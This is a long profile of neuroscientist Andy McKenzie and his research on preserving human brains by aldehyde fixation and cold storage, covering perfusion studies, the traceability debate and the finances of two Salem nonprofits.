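# Andy McKenzie: neuroscientist and brain preservation researcher

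## Training, research posts and the route to brain preservation

Andy McKenzie, who signs scientific papers as Andrew T. McKenzie, is a neuroscientist who studies how to preserve human brains after legal death, in the hope that later technology can revive the person. In *Questioning assumptions*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, McKenzie disclosed a paid job as a research scientist at Oregon Brain Preservation, a service in Salem now called Sparks Brain Preservation, and an unpaid directorship of Apex Neuroscience, a research organisation in the same city. On the discussion site LessWrong, McKenzie gives the focus of this work as structural brain preservation, which means keeping the brain's physical structure without trying to keep its cells alive.

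### The basic idea

In the *Introduction* to a collection of online essays, McKenzie defines brain preservation as protecting the information in someone's brain indefinitely, with the goal of reviving them if that ever becomes "feasible and humane". Revival is not possible today. The approach assumes that memory and personality are stored in lasting physical structures, and that keeping those structures from decaying would allow more time, possibly centuries, for revival to become possible.

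Surgery gives one reason to accept the premise. In public talks, the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston explains that surgeons sometimes cool a patient below 20 °C, until heart and brain activity have both stopped. Patients who recover still have their memories, so those memories cannot have depended on continuous brain activity. A more direct test comes from mice. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Dendritic Spines, Memory, and Brain Preservation* describes an experiment by a team under Hayashi-Takagi on dendritic spines, the tiny bumps through which a neuron receives signals. Some spines had grown larger with a memory. When the team used a fibre-optic probe to shrink just a few of them, the memory disappeared, so the mouse needed those spines to remember. It is much harder to say whether someone could work out what the mouse remembered by looking at the spines, and revival from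 a preserved brain depends on something like that.

There are two main ways to stop the decay. The older one is cooling, the basis of cryonics, which dates from the 1960s. In *Brain Freeze*, Song and Dever give the rule of thumb that every 10 °C of cooling halves the speed of chemical reactions. From body temperature to liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, that gives a slowdown of about ten million times. This is an underestimate, because the equation behind the rule is exponential and each further degree slows reactions more as the temperature falls. But when water in the tissue freezes, the ice crushes cells, so practitioners first pump antifreeze through the blood vessels. Ice can still form wherever the antifreeze doesn't reach.

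Aldehyde fixation doesn't require very low temperatures. Formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde bonds neighbouring molecules to one another and holds them close to where they were, which is why brain banks can keep brains in tubs of liquid for decades. The drawback is that no future doctor could revive the tissue just by warming it. Revival would require either repairing the brain molecule by molecule or scanning it and running a detailed computer model of it (whole brain emulation). Some preservationists combine fixation with cold storage in aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, where they fix the brain, add antifreeze and then cool it. McKenzie accepts the cryobiologists' point that nobody can store a living brain for the long term. The *Introduction* argues that this is an objection to suspended animation, which is a different project.

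All of this has to happen before information-theoretic death, the point at which no technology could infer the structure that held a person's memory and personality. Legal death usually comes earlier. It is hard to know whether a damaged brain is like a shredded letter, which someone patient could put back together, or like a letter burnt to ash and stirred, which is gone. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth has proposed a strict standard under which researchers should be able to trace the connections between neurons using volume electron microscopy, which images successive layers of tissue. McKenzie agrees that a traceable brain passes, but he does not accept that an untraceable one fails. His reasoning is that each cell probably carries a distinctive mix of molecules, which future researchers could use to match up the broken ends. That may be right, but it makes failure very hard to demonstrate,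 because some future method of inference might work despite almost any damage. McKenzie concedes that the field has no well-validated measure that predicts revival.

### Mount Sinai

McKenzie's earliest confirmed research post was at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, where the work was unrelated to reviving people. *DGCA* (McKenzie, Katsyv and colleagues, 2016) presented software for finding pairs of genes whose relationship changes between two conditions. Geneticists more often compare sick and healthy tissue one gene at a time, looking for genes that have become more or less active. That method misses cases where the activity of two genes rises and falls together in healthy tissue but not in a tumour.

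DGCA converts each correlation *r* into *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a variance of about 1/(*n* − 3) for *n* samples, and then measures the gap between the two conditions' *z* values in standard errors. If a pair of genes has a correlation of 0.8 in one condition and 0.2 in the other, with fifty samples of each, the *z* values are 1.10 and 0.20 and the gap is 4.3 standard errors. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in 70,000 tries. But twenty thousand genes form 199,990,000 pairs, so some 2,800 of them would show a gap that large by chance. To account for this, DGCA can shuffle the sample labels at random, repeat the calculation, and use the shuffled results to estimate how many of the original findings are false. In breast cancer data, the team used DGCA to find five genes whose correlation with the tumour-suppressor gene *TP53* changed when that gene carried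 mutations.

McKenzie, Moyon and colleagues (2017) studied Alzheimer's disease in *Multiscale network modeling of oligodendrocytes reveals molecular components of myelin dysregulation*. They reanalysed 376 brain samples from people with late-onset Alzheimer's and 173 from people without dementia, and identified 1,631 genes associated with oligodendrocytes, the cells that wrap nerve fibres in insulating myelin. This set contained more Alzheimer's risk genes than expected by chance. Mice without *Cnp*, one of the genes ranked as important in the study's network model, had lower levels of two proteins, BIN1 and GOT2, similar to changes seen in Alzheimer's brains. McKenzie, Wang and colleagues (2018) examined which genes each type of brain cell uses in *Brain Cell Type Specific Gene Expression and Co-expression Network Architectures*. The human samples in the Alzheimer's study came from a brain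 bank, which collects tissue from dead donors, and several of McKenzie's later papers are about how such banks should fix and store this tissue.

All three papers list Icahn's Medical Scientist Training Program, a combined medical and doctoral course, among the authors' affiliations. Journals number affiliations in the order of the authors. The programme comes third each time, and McKenzie is the only person listed first on all three papers, so the trainee was almost certainly McKenzie. The award and dates of the MD and PhD remain unconfirmed, as do the undergraduate degree and any clinical residency. A disclaimer on the essay site says that readers are not entering a physician–patient relationship, which is consistent with McKenzie being a doctor but could also have been written by a cautious layperson.

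Andrew McKenzie is a common enough name that a mix-up is a real risk, but the match looks secure here. The LessWrong account links to a personal site under the name Andrew T. McKenzie, and *Questioning assumptions* mentions "doing research at Mount Sinai". McKenzie recalls raising brain preservation with two senior researchers there, both experienced grant writers who were friendly to the idea, or at least polite about it. Each put the chance that a government agency would fund a research programme any time soon at effectively zero.

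### The Brain Preservation Foundation

McKenzie's interest was already some years old by then. In *Refactoring cryonics as structural brain preservation* (2024), McKenzie traces it to posts about cryonics by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, and sums up their effect as "I got cryopilled." McKenzie's early LessWrong posts include an update on the Brain Preservation Foundation's prize and pieces on unrelated topics, such as how abstractly to think about a task. A comment from the same account helps explain the tone of McKenzie's later work. In it, McKenzie argues that contrarians who really believe in their ideas should take care not to seem like contrarians, and should present the odd idea as a fairly ordinary part of a sensible outlook.

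In 2010 John Smart, a futurist, was looking for people interested in preserving brains chemically, without cold storage. According to the *Introduction*, which relies on Smart's own account, he looked up "chemopreservation" as a web address, found that Hayworth already owned it, and got in touch through the registration details. They chose "brain preservation" as the more inclusive name and started the Foundation together. McKenzie approves of the name because it puts the brain at the centre of a movement that had focused too much on bodies, and has also coined an alternative, "brain conservation", to stress the long period of care after the initial procedure.

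The AI safety institute MIRI (2014) described the Brain Preservation Foundation as an organisation that set out to "skeptically evaluate" cryonics and rival methods by checking how well they preserve neural circuitry at the nanometre scale. The work particularly suited Kenneth Hayworth, whose Foundation biography describes his research at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia Farm campus on imaging ever larger volumes of brain tissue with electron microscopes. The Foundation worked mainly through a prize. Shermer records in *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* that the Small Mammal Brain Preservation Prize was awarded in January 2016 for work at the company 21st Century Medicine, whose researchers had preserved a rabbit brain by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. The prize rewarded the preservation of structure and did not test whether that structure still held recoverable memories.

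Two months before that award, on 23 November 2015, the Brain Preservation Foundation (2015) published an interview with Adam Marblestone under McKenzie's byline. Marblestone was then a research scientist in Ed Boyden's group at MIT and an adviser to the Foundation. He had written about a proposed method for tagging the proteins on either side of a synapse with RNA and reading the tags under a microscope. The method could contribute to what he called a "Rosetta Brain", a single brain in which researchers measure several kinds of information at once.

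In *Adam Marblestone on Rosetta Brains and Markers of Synapse Function*, McKenzie asked which molecules at the synapse matter for memory or personality. Marblestone did not think anyone knew yet, but favoured the neurexins, a family of adhesion proteins that cells can assemble in over a thousand variants, enough to label circuits with something like a code. McKenzie then asked whether fixation, by bonding proteins together, might make some of that molecular information inaccessible. Marblestone replied that researchers already get plenty of useful protein and RNA data from fixed tissue, but that how much they can get depends on the exact conditions, and that rapid vitrification (cooling tissue into a glass-like solid) might even be necessary. McKenzie pursued the question in a sole-author 2019 review of what glutaraldehyde does to nucleic acids, proteins, lipids and carbohydrates, which is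 the first entry on the essay site's list of *Publications*.

No staff page or filing confirms that McKenzie has held an office at the Brain Preservation Foundation. The Foundation lists Hayworth as president and Smart as vice president, and its *BPF Advisory Board* lists dozens of people, including Hanson and Shermer, but not McKenzie. The disclosure in *Questioning assumptions* is probably the best evidence, since it mentions even an unpaid directorship but not the Foundation. McKenzie most likely contributed as a volunteer.

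### The essays and the turn to fixation

McKenzie wrote the essay collection in free time and published it as a draft to attract criticism. In the *Introduction*, McKenzie writes, "I expect that much of what I have written is wrong", and explains that he or she may have misread a source, relied on an outdated or biased one, or followed a mistaken scientific consensus. McKenzie welcomes corrections but would prefer that critics work out a better view and publish it.

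McKenzie's stated motive is to save lives. "I am not obsessed with personally not dying," the *Introduction* says, and it asks anyone with a convincing case that brain preservation will not save lives to come forward, so that McKenzie can stop wasting time on it. McKenzie already favours the idea, calling it "kind of obvious" in the same essay and predicting that most of society will accept it if technology keeps advancing and civilisation survives. McKenzie also says the essay is not meant to persuade readers to sign up, and declines to endorse any organisation that offers the service. McKenzie has since taken a salary from one such organisation, so readers can no longer treat the essays as the work of someone with no professional stake.

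The *Introduction* quotes the neuroscientist Ken Miller, who told Hayworth in 2019 that a way to cheat death is "as illusory now as it has always been". McKenzie replies that people said much the same about flying machines until 1903, and concludes that arguments from past failure favor neither side. This seems too generous to preservation, because birds had already shown that flight was possible, whereas nobody has ever seen a fixed brain revived. McKenzie is more persuasive when separating what scientists can test from what they cannot. They can and should check now whether a method preserves structure, but the possibility of revival will stay "non-evidence based" until someone achieves it or shows that it cannot work.

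Much of McKenzie's work now concerns storing brains in fixative indefinitely, with no freezing at any stage. McKenzie first read this proposal in about 2017 and found it "bizarre and outlandish". Between 2020 and 2022, McKenzie looked into cheaper alternatives to deep cold, mostly embedding fixed brains in paraffin, epoxy and other polymers, and studied storage in fluid largely for completeness. In March 2022, McKenzie made the general case for brain preservation to effective altruists in *Brain preservation to prevent involuntary death*.

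A 2013 paper by Rosoklija and colleagues changed McKenzie's mind the same year, on what McKenzie thinks was a second reading. The team had stained human and monkey brain tissue stored in formalin, a formaldehyde solution, for between 15 months and 55 years. One picture showed neurons from a human brain that had been in formalin for 50 years, with their dendritic spines still visible. In *Refactoring cryonics as structural brain preservation*, McKenzie calls it a "viewquake". The stain marks only 1–5% of cells, but aldehydes act on all of the tissue, so McKenzie reasoned that the other cells had probably fared no worse, and that the tissue might also stay preserved for 150 years.

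This argument is a strong reason to investigate fluid preservation, but it is not proof that the method works, and McKenzie does not present it as such. The stain shows the outlines of cells under a light microscope, but not the condition of the synapses and molecules that Marblestone had talked about, and a brain that lasts fifty years may not last 150. McKenzie immediately told a friend in the lab about the picture and later published a review of fluid preservation. By September 2024, McKenzie was working as a researcher at Oregon Brain Preservation and was still "not sure whether fluid preservation will work".

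## Research on fixing and storing human brains

A brain can last for decades in fixative only if the fixative reaches all of it before the cells break down. In most of his papers since 2019, McKenzie studies how often this happens when fixation starts hours or days after death. John Crary, a neuropathologist at Mount Sinai's brain bank, is a co-author of nearly all of them, and staff of the Salem service, chiefly Macy Garrood and Alicia Keberle, are co-authors of the later ones. The findings are also useful to researchers with no interest in revival, because brain banks need well-preserved tissue for studying disease.

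### What fixative does

McKenzie's 2019 review of glutaraldehyde covered its chemistry. Each molecule has a reactive group at both ends, so it can bridge two neighbouring proteins, and enough of these bridges set the inside of the cell into a gel. According to *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), this takes minutes once the chemical arrives and holds most of the proteins in the cell fluid in place. A fixative that kept cells in shape but washed out their contents would be a poor way to preserve a person, but McKenzie and his colleagues don't expect glutaraldehyde to remove most large molecules from the brain. The losses seen under electron microscopes come mainly from later steps, especially drying the sample.

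Fixation also kills the cells by any current measure and can distort proteins. Pumping any fluid through the brain disturbs the balance of charged particles across cell membranes. McKenzie and his coauthors accept this disturbance because people can keep long-term memories after a temporary loss of blood flow, which upsets the same balance.

In the procedure they describe, a team cools the brain to about 4 °C as soon as possible after legal death, pumps fixative through its arteries if they are still open, and takes it out of the skull. The brain then soaks in fixative for weeks or months before going into a storage fluid.

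### Why delay blocks perfusion

Perfusion is the standard method in laboratory animals because blood vessels can carry the fixative throughout the brain. In *Perfusion fixation in brain banking*, McFadden, Walsh and colleagues (2019) screened 4,489 abstracts to find out whether it also works better than immersion in humans. They found 35 studies, covering 558 perfused brains, and concluded with moderate confidence that perfusion preserves tissue as well as immersion or better, in the same time or less. This result is weaker than the animal work would suggest, and it rests on subjective judgments of how the tissue looked. One team began perfusion within two minutes of death but still found no fixation in two of its five brains, probably because the circulation had failed beforehand.

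In 2022 McKenzie, Woodoff-Leith, Crary and others published a technical report on perfusing brains after removing them from the skull. Removal makes the arteries easier to reach and lets a technician feel the tissue harden. But Garrood, Keberle and colleagues later recalled in *Mechanical perfusion in brain banking* (2025) that the team had noticed swelling, and that scans had shown the procedure could let air into the vessels. The Salem group now usually separates the head from the body and perfuses the brain inside the skull, through the internal carotid arteries in the neck.

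Within two or three minutes of the heart stopping, the fluid that surrounds the brain begins to seep into the tissue. Astrocytes, support cells that wrap around the capillaries, take up fluid and swell, which squeezes the capillaries from outside. Blood clots inside the vessels, and cells in the capillary walls contract. The walls also become leaky, so fixative may soak into the nearest tissue and make it swell instead of travelling further. Garrood and her co-authors suggest that the blockage then reinforces itself, because fluid keeps flushing the open vessels while debris builds up in the closed ones. In rabbits, 10–15 minutes without blood flow was enough to leave patches that no fluid could enter next to patches that perfused normally.

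Their study covered 77 human donors. The team graded perfusion by eye and by CT scan, and examined eleven of the brains under a microscope. Longer delays were correlated with worse grades by eye (*r* = −0.45), which suggests that delay accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in those grades. The correlation with CT grades was weaker (*r* = −0.29) and could have been chance. How the person died probably matters a great deal, because a long decline can fill the vessels with clots before death, but the team often lacked the information to grade this factor.

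The most worrying findings came from the microscope slides. Large vessels were often clear while the capillaries beside them were still full of blood, so a brain can look well perfused from the outside when much of it is not. Vessel clearance, scored from 0 to 3, averaged 1.59 in the frontal cortex and 0.45 in the cerebellum. In 36 brains that had only been soaked, the frontal cortex averaged 0.42. Perfusion does clear vessels, then, but seldom all of them. It can also do harm. In 14 of the 66 cases with a record, tissue bulged towards the spinal canal, a sign of swelling.

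Injecting fixative by hand with a syringe worked about as well as using a pump. High pressure at the start predicted poor results on the CT scan (*r* = −0.61), so a team could use the initial pressure reading to decide early whether to continue.

### What soaking can reach

Immersion doesn't depend on open vessels, and it may fix the outermost few millimetres better than perfusion does when clots are present. But it is slow to fix deep tissue. The distance fixative travels grows with the square root of time, so going twice as deep takes four times as long. McFadden and colleagues cite an estimate of 20 to 46 days for enough formaldehyde to reach the innermost parts of a hemisphere. On those figures, it gets halfway in 5 to 12 days.

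In *Postmortem changes in brain cell structure* (2023), Krassner, Kauffman and colleagues reviewed 172 studies of how brain cells change shape after death. Membranes begin to deform within minutes, but the relationships between structures, such as which branch joins which cell, seem to survive longer. The structure of the membranes usually disappears over several hours to several days.

Without cooling, the core of the brain would probably be lost before the fixative arrived, but cooling improves the odds considerably. If every 10 °C drop halves the speed of decay, a brain at 4 °C decays about ten times more slowly than one at body temperature, so 20 to 46 days in a cold bath do about as much damage as two to five days at body temperature. That is still near or beyond the upper end of Krassner's range, although the studies behind it used different temperatures and species, so the comparison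 is rough. The estimate is consistent with the mixed results that McKenzie and colleagues describe, in which some investigators find decomposed tissue deep in immersion-fixed brains and others find it acceptable. They recommend calculating each region's total exposure to decay, adjusted for temperature, and comparing it with the tissue's condition under a microscope.

A soft brain is also easy to damage during removal. Wolf, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Brain extraction for fixed tissue banking*, recorded 105 extractions, and in 62% of them the saw or chisel marked the brain. They tried stiffening one brain by soaking it inside the opened skull before removing it. A tracer visible on CT hardly entered this brain over several days, whereas in a brain soaked outside the skull the tracer moved several centimetres by day five. The result is preliminary, with only one brain in each condition,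 but it would be expected if the skull covers most of the brain's surface.

### Storage in fluid or in the cold

Time matters much less once a brain is fixed. In *Fluid preservation in brain banking* (2024), McKenzie, Nnadi and colleagues reviewed the usual practice of storing fixed brains in liquid. Formaldehyde first links mainly proteins, then gradually retains a wider range of molecules. Researchers have often reported intact cell structure after several decades, but a minority have found storage damage, perhaps because some fats never bond and slowly drift. Thickening the fluid with glycerol might slow this drift. If a custodian notices in time that fluid is inadequate, they can still move the brain into cold storage or embed it in resin.

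Perfusion is also a problem for the cold storage of unfixed brains. In *Cryopreservation of brain cell structure* (2024), McKenzie, Thorn and colleagues collected 146 observations from 97 studies. Thin samples can be cooled to a glass-like state with excellent preservation, but a whole brain needs antifreeze pumped rapidly through its vessels, and the evidence that this works is much more limited.

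Fixing a brain before freezing it removes the need to hurry. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, soaked three fixed human brains in increasingly strong antifreeze and tracked its spread by CT. The signal took about nine months to settle throughout the brain. They tested freezing on small pieces of dog brain. In the first trial, they soaked the tissue too briefly, and ice damaged the white matter. A slower version, with glutaraldehyde added earlier, preserved the fine structure. They kept that tissue at −20 °C for only seven days, so the result shows that tissue can survive soaking, freezing and thawing, but not how it would fare over a century.

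### The case for a bridge

*Structural brain preservation* uses this research to make a case to doctors and scientists. McKenzie's twelve co-authors include Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, the Harvard geneticist George Church, John Smart of the Brain Preservation Foundation and Emil Kendziorra of the European Biostasis Foundation.

Their argument starts from the view that a person survives as long as things like memory and personality continue, and that these depend on the brain. Besides the evidence from surgery that these can outlast a pause in brain activity, they cite avalanche victims who recovered after their hearts had stopped in the cold, and experiments in which worms kept signs of a memory through freezing and thawing. To work out which brain structures matter, they point out that people can recall an old memory in under a second, using brain regions centimetres apart. They think only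 electrical signals running through the connectome are fast enough for this. Those signals also depend on molecules such as ion channels and receptors. They conclude that a preservation method should keep the connectome and the molecules that determine how it behaves, or at least enough of both to infer the rest.

Nobody can confirm today that a method has done this. The paper therefore distinguishes "verifiable" preservation, which doesn't yet exist, from "experimental" preservation, a best effort made with the uncertainty acknowledged. It argues that the experimental kind has a "non-negligible chance" of working and that people should be free to choose it after being told plainly that it may fail. It gives no number, so a reader who accepts every step of the argument could still put the chance at one in two or one in a thousand, and the case for spending money on it depends heavily on that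 estimate.

The paper's reasoning helps explain why McKenzie doesn't freeze a mouse and revive it. Reversible freezing is a separate project, and even if it succeeded, it would not help people whose blood vessels had already closed. A fixed mouse could also have every synapse in place and still be impossible to revive by any present means, so failing to wake it would not show whether its memories were still there. These are good reasons not to make reviving a mouse a precondition, but they leave the programme without the one demonstration that would persuade almost everybody.

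*Biostasis* (2024), a research roadmap from Apex Neuroscience, 21st Century Medicine, the Allen Institute and other organisations, lists topics to study, from a patient's health before cardiac arrest to eventual revival. Updates are planned every two years. Some proposals address the perfusion problem, such as finding out whether blood thinners taken before death keep the vessels open, and when a team should give up on perfusion and soak the brain in fixative instead. Others concern patients who die alone, for whom a wearable monitor could raise the alarm. Another research question is how much dementia would make preservation pointless. For fluid storage, *Biostasis* proposes keeping fixed brains at raised temperatures to speed up ageing, because waiting centuries for results is impractical.

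### Does a brain have to be traceable?

McKenzie and Kenneth Hayworth disagree about whether a brain must be traceable with today's electron microscopes to count as well preserved. A pig brain preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation met Hayworth's standard and won the Foundation's larger prize in 2018. As of 2024, McKenzie and colleagues knew of no published method that had reliably met that standard for a whole human brain.

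McKenzie's doubts about what a failed test means come partly from how brains decay. Bubbles that form in dying tissue can squash a nerve fibre until it no longer shows in the image, even though the fibre is still there. The tiny packets of transmitter at a synapse can burst, but their molecules stay nearby for a while. McKenzie hopes to match broken ends by their mix of molecules, including proteins on the cell's surface that could act as a barcode. The great advantage of Hayworth's test is that people can apply it now and a preservation method can fail it.

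Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the question in *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue*. They examined nine human brains and one dog brain with an electron microscope, looking for pale areas between cells where the membranes had become indistinct and thin fibres seemed to be missing. For each brain, they graded five images from the cortex and five from the thalamus, which lies much deeper. The table shows how many images had this damage.

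| Brain | Delay before preservation | Cortex | Thalamus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 (dog) | 1.5 hours | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 78 | 2.5 hours | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 7 | 4.25 hours | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 30 | 17 hours | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 34 | 20 hours | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 55 | 36 hours | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 66 | 61 hours | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 37 | 72 hours | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 59 | 91 hours | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
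| 57 (soaked only) | 96 hours | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Surprisingly, delay did not significantly predict damage, but ten brains are too few to conclude that it doesn't matter. Every human thalamus showed some damage, which matters because preserving the brain requires preserving more than the cortex. If perfusion missed the thalamus, fixative reached it only after soaking in from the surface, which would explain the poor results there.

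The team also tried to trace synapses and fibres in three cortical samples. They could follow every synapse they identified until it ended or the images ran out, and in the dog and donor 7 they could follow some of the attached fibres. The third sample was harder to trace. The paper attributes it to donor 35, who is not in its list of donors. The results are promising but far from showing that a whole brain could be traced, since each stack had ten slices, each 80 nanometres thick, and so covered a depth of less than a thousandth of a millimetre.

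The light microscopy result was more interesting for McKenzie's side of the argument. The team stained the internal scaffolding of nerve fibres in the same ten brains, and in the human ones the fibres looked continuous even after 96 hours. A possible explanation is that osmium, a main stain in electron microscopy, binds mostly to fats in cell membranes, which break down quickly after death. If the proteins last longer, a fibre could disappear from the electron microscope image while much of it was still there.

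This is suggestive, but the light microscope cannot separate the thinnest fibres or show exactly what connects to what. Those are the details in dispute. The stained samples also came from the opposite side of each brain, which may have been better or worse preserved. The paper leaves open whether the missing fibres had decayed or just did not show up.

Some outside evidence supports the second possibility. In *Optimization of ultrastructural preservation of human brain for transmission electron microscopy*, Sele, Wernitznig and colleagues (2019) got better images of human neurons by combining chemical fixation with rapid freezing than with the standard resin method. So the preparation sometimes causes a bad image. But they considered the results acceptable only up to 16 hours after death, and the delay was longer for seven of the nine human brains in Garrood's study.

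Garrood and her co-authors suggest two methods that could narrow the disagreement. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to make small structures visible, and electron microscopy can be combined with antibodies that label particular proteins. If labelled fibres ran unbroken through the pale areas, Hayworth's test would be rejecting brains that still had their wiring. If the labels were scattered at random, the fibres would probably be gone.

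The barcode idea needs its own test, which could have two stages. In the first, researchers would trace neurons in well-preserved tissue, record the proteins along each one, hide a section of the image, and ask someone else to reconnect the ends using the proteins alone. If neighbouring neurons of the same type carried nearly the same mixture of proteins, the idea would be doubtful even for tissue that hadn't decayed. The second stage would use animals with a few neurons marked in advance. After a measured delay, the researchers would fix the brain and hide the marks from the person matching the neurons. Accurate matching after delays too long for ordinary tracing to work would support McKenzie. If accuracy fell to chance as soon as tracing failed, that would be strong evidence for using Hayworth's standard in practice.

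McKenzie is probably right that a brain is not necessarily lost if it cannot be traced. But someone choosing a preservation method today should count untraceability heavily against it, because recovering such a brain would depend on inference techniques that may never exist. *Structural brain preservation* accepts much of this. It calls for testing such techniques soon and keeps full traceability, with no inference needed, as the goal.

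The dispute also matters less for people who can plan when they die. McKenzie agrees that the best preservation quality now available comes from perfusion after medical assistance in dying (MAID), in which a terminally ill person ends their life with drugs that a clinician prescribes or gives. The advantage depends on prompt perfusion. Two donors in the ultrastructure study had used MAID. Donor 7, perfused after 4.25 hours, had a clean cortex and a damaged thalamus, while donor 34, perfused after 20 hours, had damage in both. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (2026) describes another patient, whose autopsy began 20 hours after an assisted death. The team soaked the brain without perfusing it. Synapses were still visible in a sample from the back of the brain, but the surrounding tissue was full of holes.

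## Apex Neuroscience and the brain preservation service in Salem

McKenzie works with two nonprofits in Salem. Sparks Brain Preservation preserves and stores people's brains, and Apex Neuroscience does research. Jordan Sparks founded Sparks Brain Preservation and is an officer of Apex, so most of the people who publish studies of the preservation method also offer it to the dying.

### Two nonprofits

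Sparks trained as a dentist in Oregon, disliked the software available to dental practices, and wrote his own, Open Dental, which made him rich enough to start a preservation service. Cryonics Society's *Jordan Sparks* (2026), a friendly but not uncritical profile, dates his first announcement of the plan to 2002 and the founding of Oregon Cryonics to 2005. At first the organisation only helped local people sign up with larger providers. It began preserving people itself in about 2015, according to Max Harms's *Nectome* (2026), and has since renamed itself twice, to Oregon Brain Preservation and then Sparks Brain Preservation. By spring 2026 it had preserved 21 people and 11 pets.

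Sparks Brain Preservation is a taxable mutual-benefit corporation, a kind of nonprofit that serves its members. It holds a state licence to receive donated bodies for research. Apex is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts, which is probably one reason there is a second organisation.

Apex's 2023 tax return, reproduced in Intellispect's *Apex Neuroscience*, lists McKenzie as president, Sparks as secretary and treasurer, and Felix Richter as vice president. McKenzie received $62,600, and the other two received nothing. The return lists his position as five hours a week, so the money presumably also paid for research. Apex's work that year included reviewing preservation protocols, looking for ways to measure preservation quality, and preparing to open a brain bank.

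Apex took in $72,494 in 2023, all of it payment for services rather than donations. The return doesn't name the customer. Sparks's own service seems most likely, but that is a guess. Apex spent $72,600, leaving a shortfall of $106. Its net debt at the end of the year was also $106, so it apparently started 2023 with nothing, as a new organisation would. Cause IQ's *Apex Neuroscience* profile gives 2024 as the year of formation, but this is probably the year Apex became tax-exempt, which Holdings' *Apex Neuroscience* profile dates to June 2024.

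The Cryonics Society credits Sparks with establishing Apex. McKenzie was president in the first year for which there are accounts, but it is unconfirmed whether he co-founded it. His pay seems to have come from elsewhere since then. He has described his Apex directorship as unpaid, and PlainCharity's *APEX NEUROSCIENCE* profile lists annual revenue of about $11,000, which wouldn't cover a salary like his in 2023. The Cryonics Society now calls him the principal research scientist at Sparks Brain Preservation.

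### How a preservation works

In the best case, the technicians don't have to travel. Oregon lets non-residents use its assisted dying law if doctors expect them to live less than six months, and Sparks has a visitor room next to its procedure room. For other clients in the continental United States, technicians usually fly out and work at a cooperating funeral home, according to Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* page. If someone dies suddenly, the service may ask a local pathologist to help.

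The technicians perfuse the brain first if its vessels are still usable, then remove it with part of the spinal cord and soak it in fixative. If the tissue has gone without blood for too long, they skip the perfusion. *Two paths toward improved structural preservation in brain banking* suggests speeding up the soak by putting fixative into the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities inside the brain, so that it also spreads outwards from the middle. This might help the thalamus, which lies beside one of these cavities and was poorly preserved in the group's electron microscope study.

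The next stage turns fixation into aldehyde-based cryopreservation. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains*, a March 2026 preprint by McKenzie, Crary and others, gives a reason for it. Researchers rely on antibodies to locate molecules in tissue, but after long storage in fluid, antibodies no longer recognise some of those molecules, a loss that cold should slow.

Technicians soak the fixed brain in gradually stronger antifreeze, finishing at 50% ethylene glycol by volume. If they went straight to the strongest solution, water would leave the tissue faster than antifreeze could replace it, and the brain would shrink. An equal mixture of ethylene glycol and water stays liquid down to about −37 °C, so a brain full of it can go into an ordinary freezer at −20 °C without forming ice. By the usual rule of thumb for cooling, chemical reactions in the brain would be about five times slower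 in that freezer than in a refrigerator at 4 °C.

The prize-winning method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, instead pumps the antifreeze through the blood vessels. This requires a chemical to open the blood–brain barrier, the lining that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. In *less dead*, Aurelia Song, who developed the method with the cryobiologist Greg Fahy, calls this step critical. Soaking is far slower, but it can reach tissue whose vessels have closed.

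It is unclear how many of the service's clients have had both fixation and storage below zero, but most have probably had only the fixation. In 2026 one of its research scientists described aldehyde-based cryopreservation, which combines the two, as the method it uses. But in September 2026 the service was still telling clients that it would keep their brains in preservative fluid at refrigerator temperature, and Harms had reported in the spring that it hoped to move to storage below zero within a couple of years.

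Clients can also ask for storage in liquid nitrogen, which costs $8,000 extra for a brain and requires many months of antifreeze treatment first. Former cryonics members often want this option, although Sparks Brain Preservation says the result is probably slightly worse than with its standard method because brains crack at that temperature.

### From free to $45,000

In 2024 McKenzie and Sparks published *Developing an inclusive and transparent structural brain preservation program*. That year they offered free preservation to people in Washington, Oregon and northern California who joined a research study, in which staff took very small samples of each brain to measure how well it was preserved. When Sparks was interviewed for the London Futurists podcast episode *The low-cost future of preserving brains, with Jordan Sparks*, he was still running the service under its Oregon name.

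When a LessWrong reader asked what preservation would cost without the subsidy, McKenzie gave a rough, unofficial estimate for someone who died in Salem. He put labour at $500–1,000, chemicals and disposable equipment at $100–300, and the death certificate, cremation and funeral home at $1,000–1,500. He called storage "very difficult to estimate", but said it might be $1,000–2,000. These figures add up to $2,600–4,800. The exchange took place between 11 September and 18 November 2024, judging by the posts McKenzie published before and after it.

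By September 2026 Sparks Brain Preservation was charging $45,000, nine to seventeen times McKenzie's estimate, mainly because the price covers a different service. McKenzie was estimating the cost of one local case, while the $45,000 covers sending a team to a client anywhere in the continental United States, preserving the brain, and transporting and cremating the body. The service says that most of the money goes on this rapid response, but gives no breakdown. Rapid response would have to account for 89–94% of the price for the rest to match McKenzie's estimate. If it accounted for only 60%, the remaining $18,000 would be several times his estimate, and clients would probably be helping to pay for things he had left out, such as permanent staff and new buildings. Harms reports that the organisation says it is building five more facilities.

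The storage figure is the one most likely to be too low. Nectome, a rival company that Song co-founded, plans to invest about a hundred times each client's annual storage cost, so that the returns can pay for storage indefinitely. By that rule, McKenzie's $1,000–2,000 would cover $10–20 a year. That might be enough for one container among thousands in a shared cold room, but it seems unlikely to be enough for an organisation with a few dozen brains.

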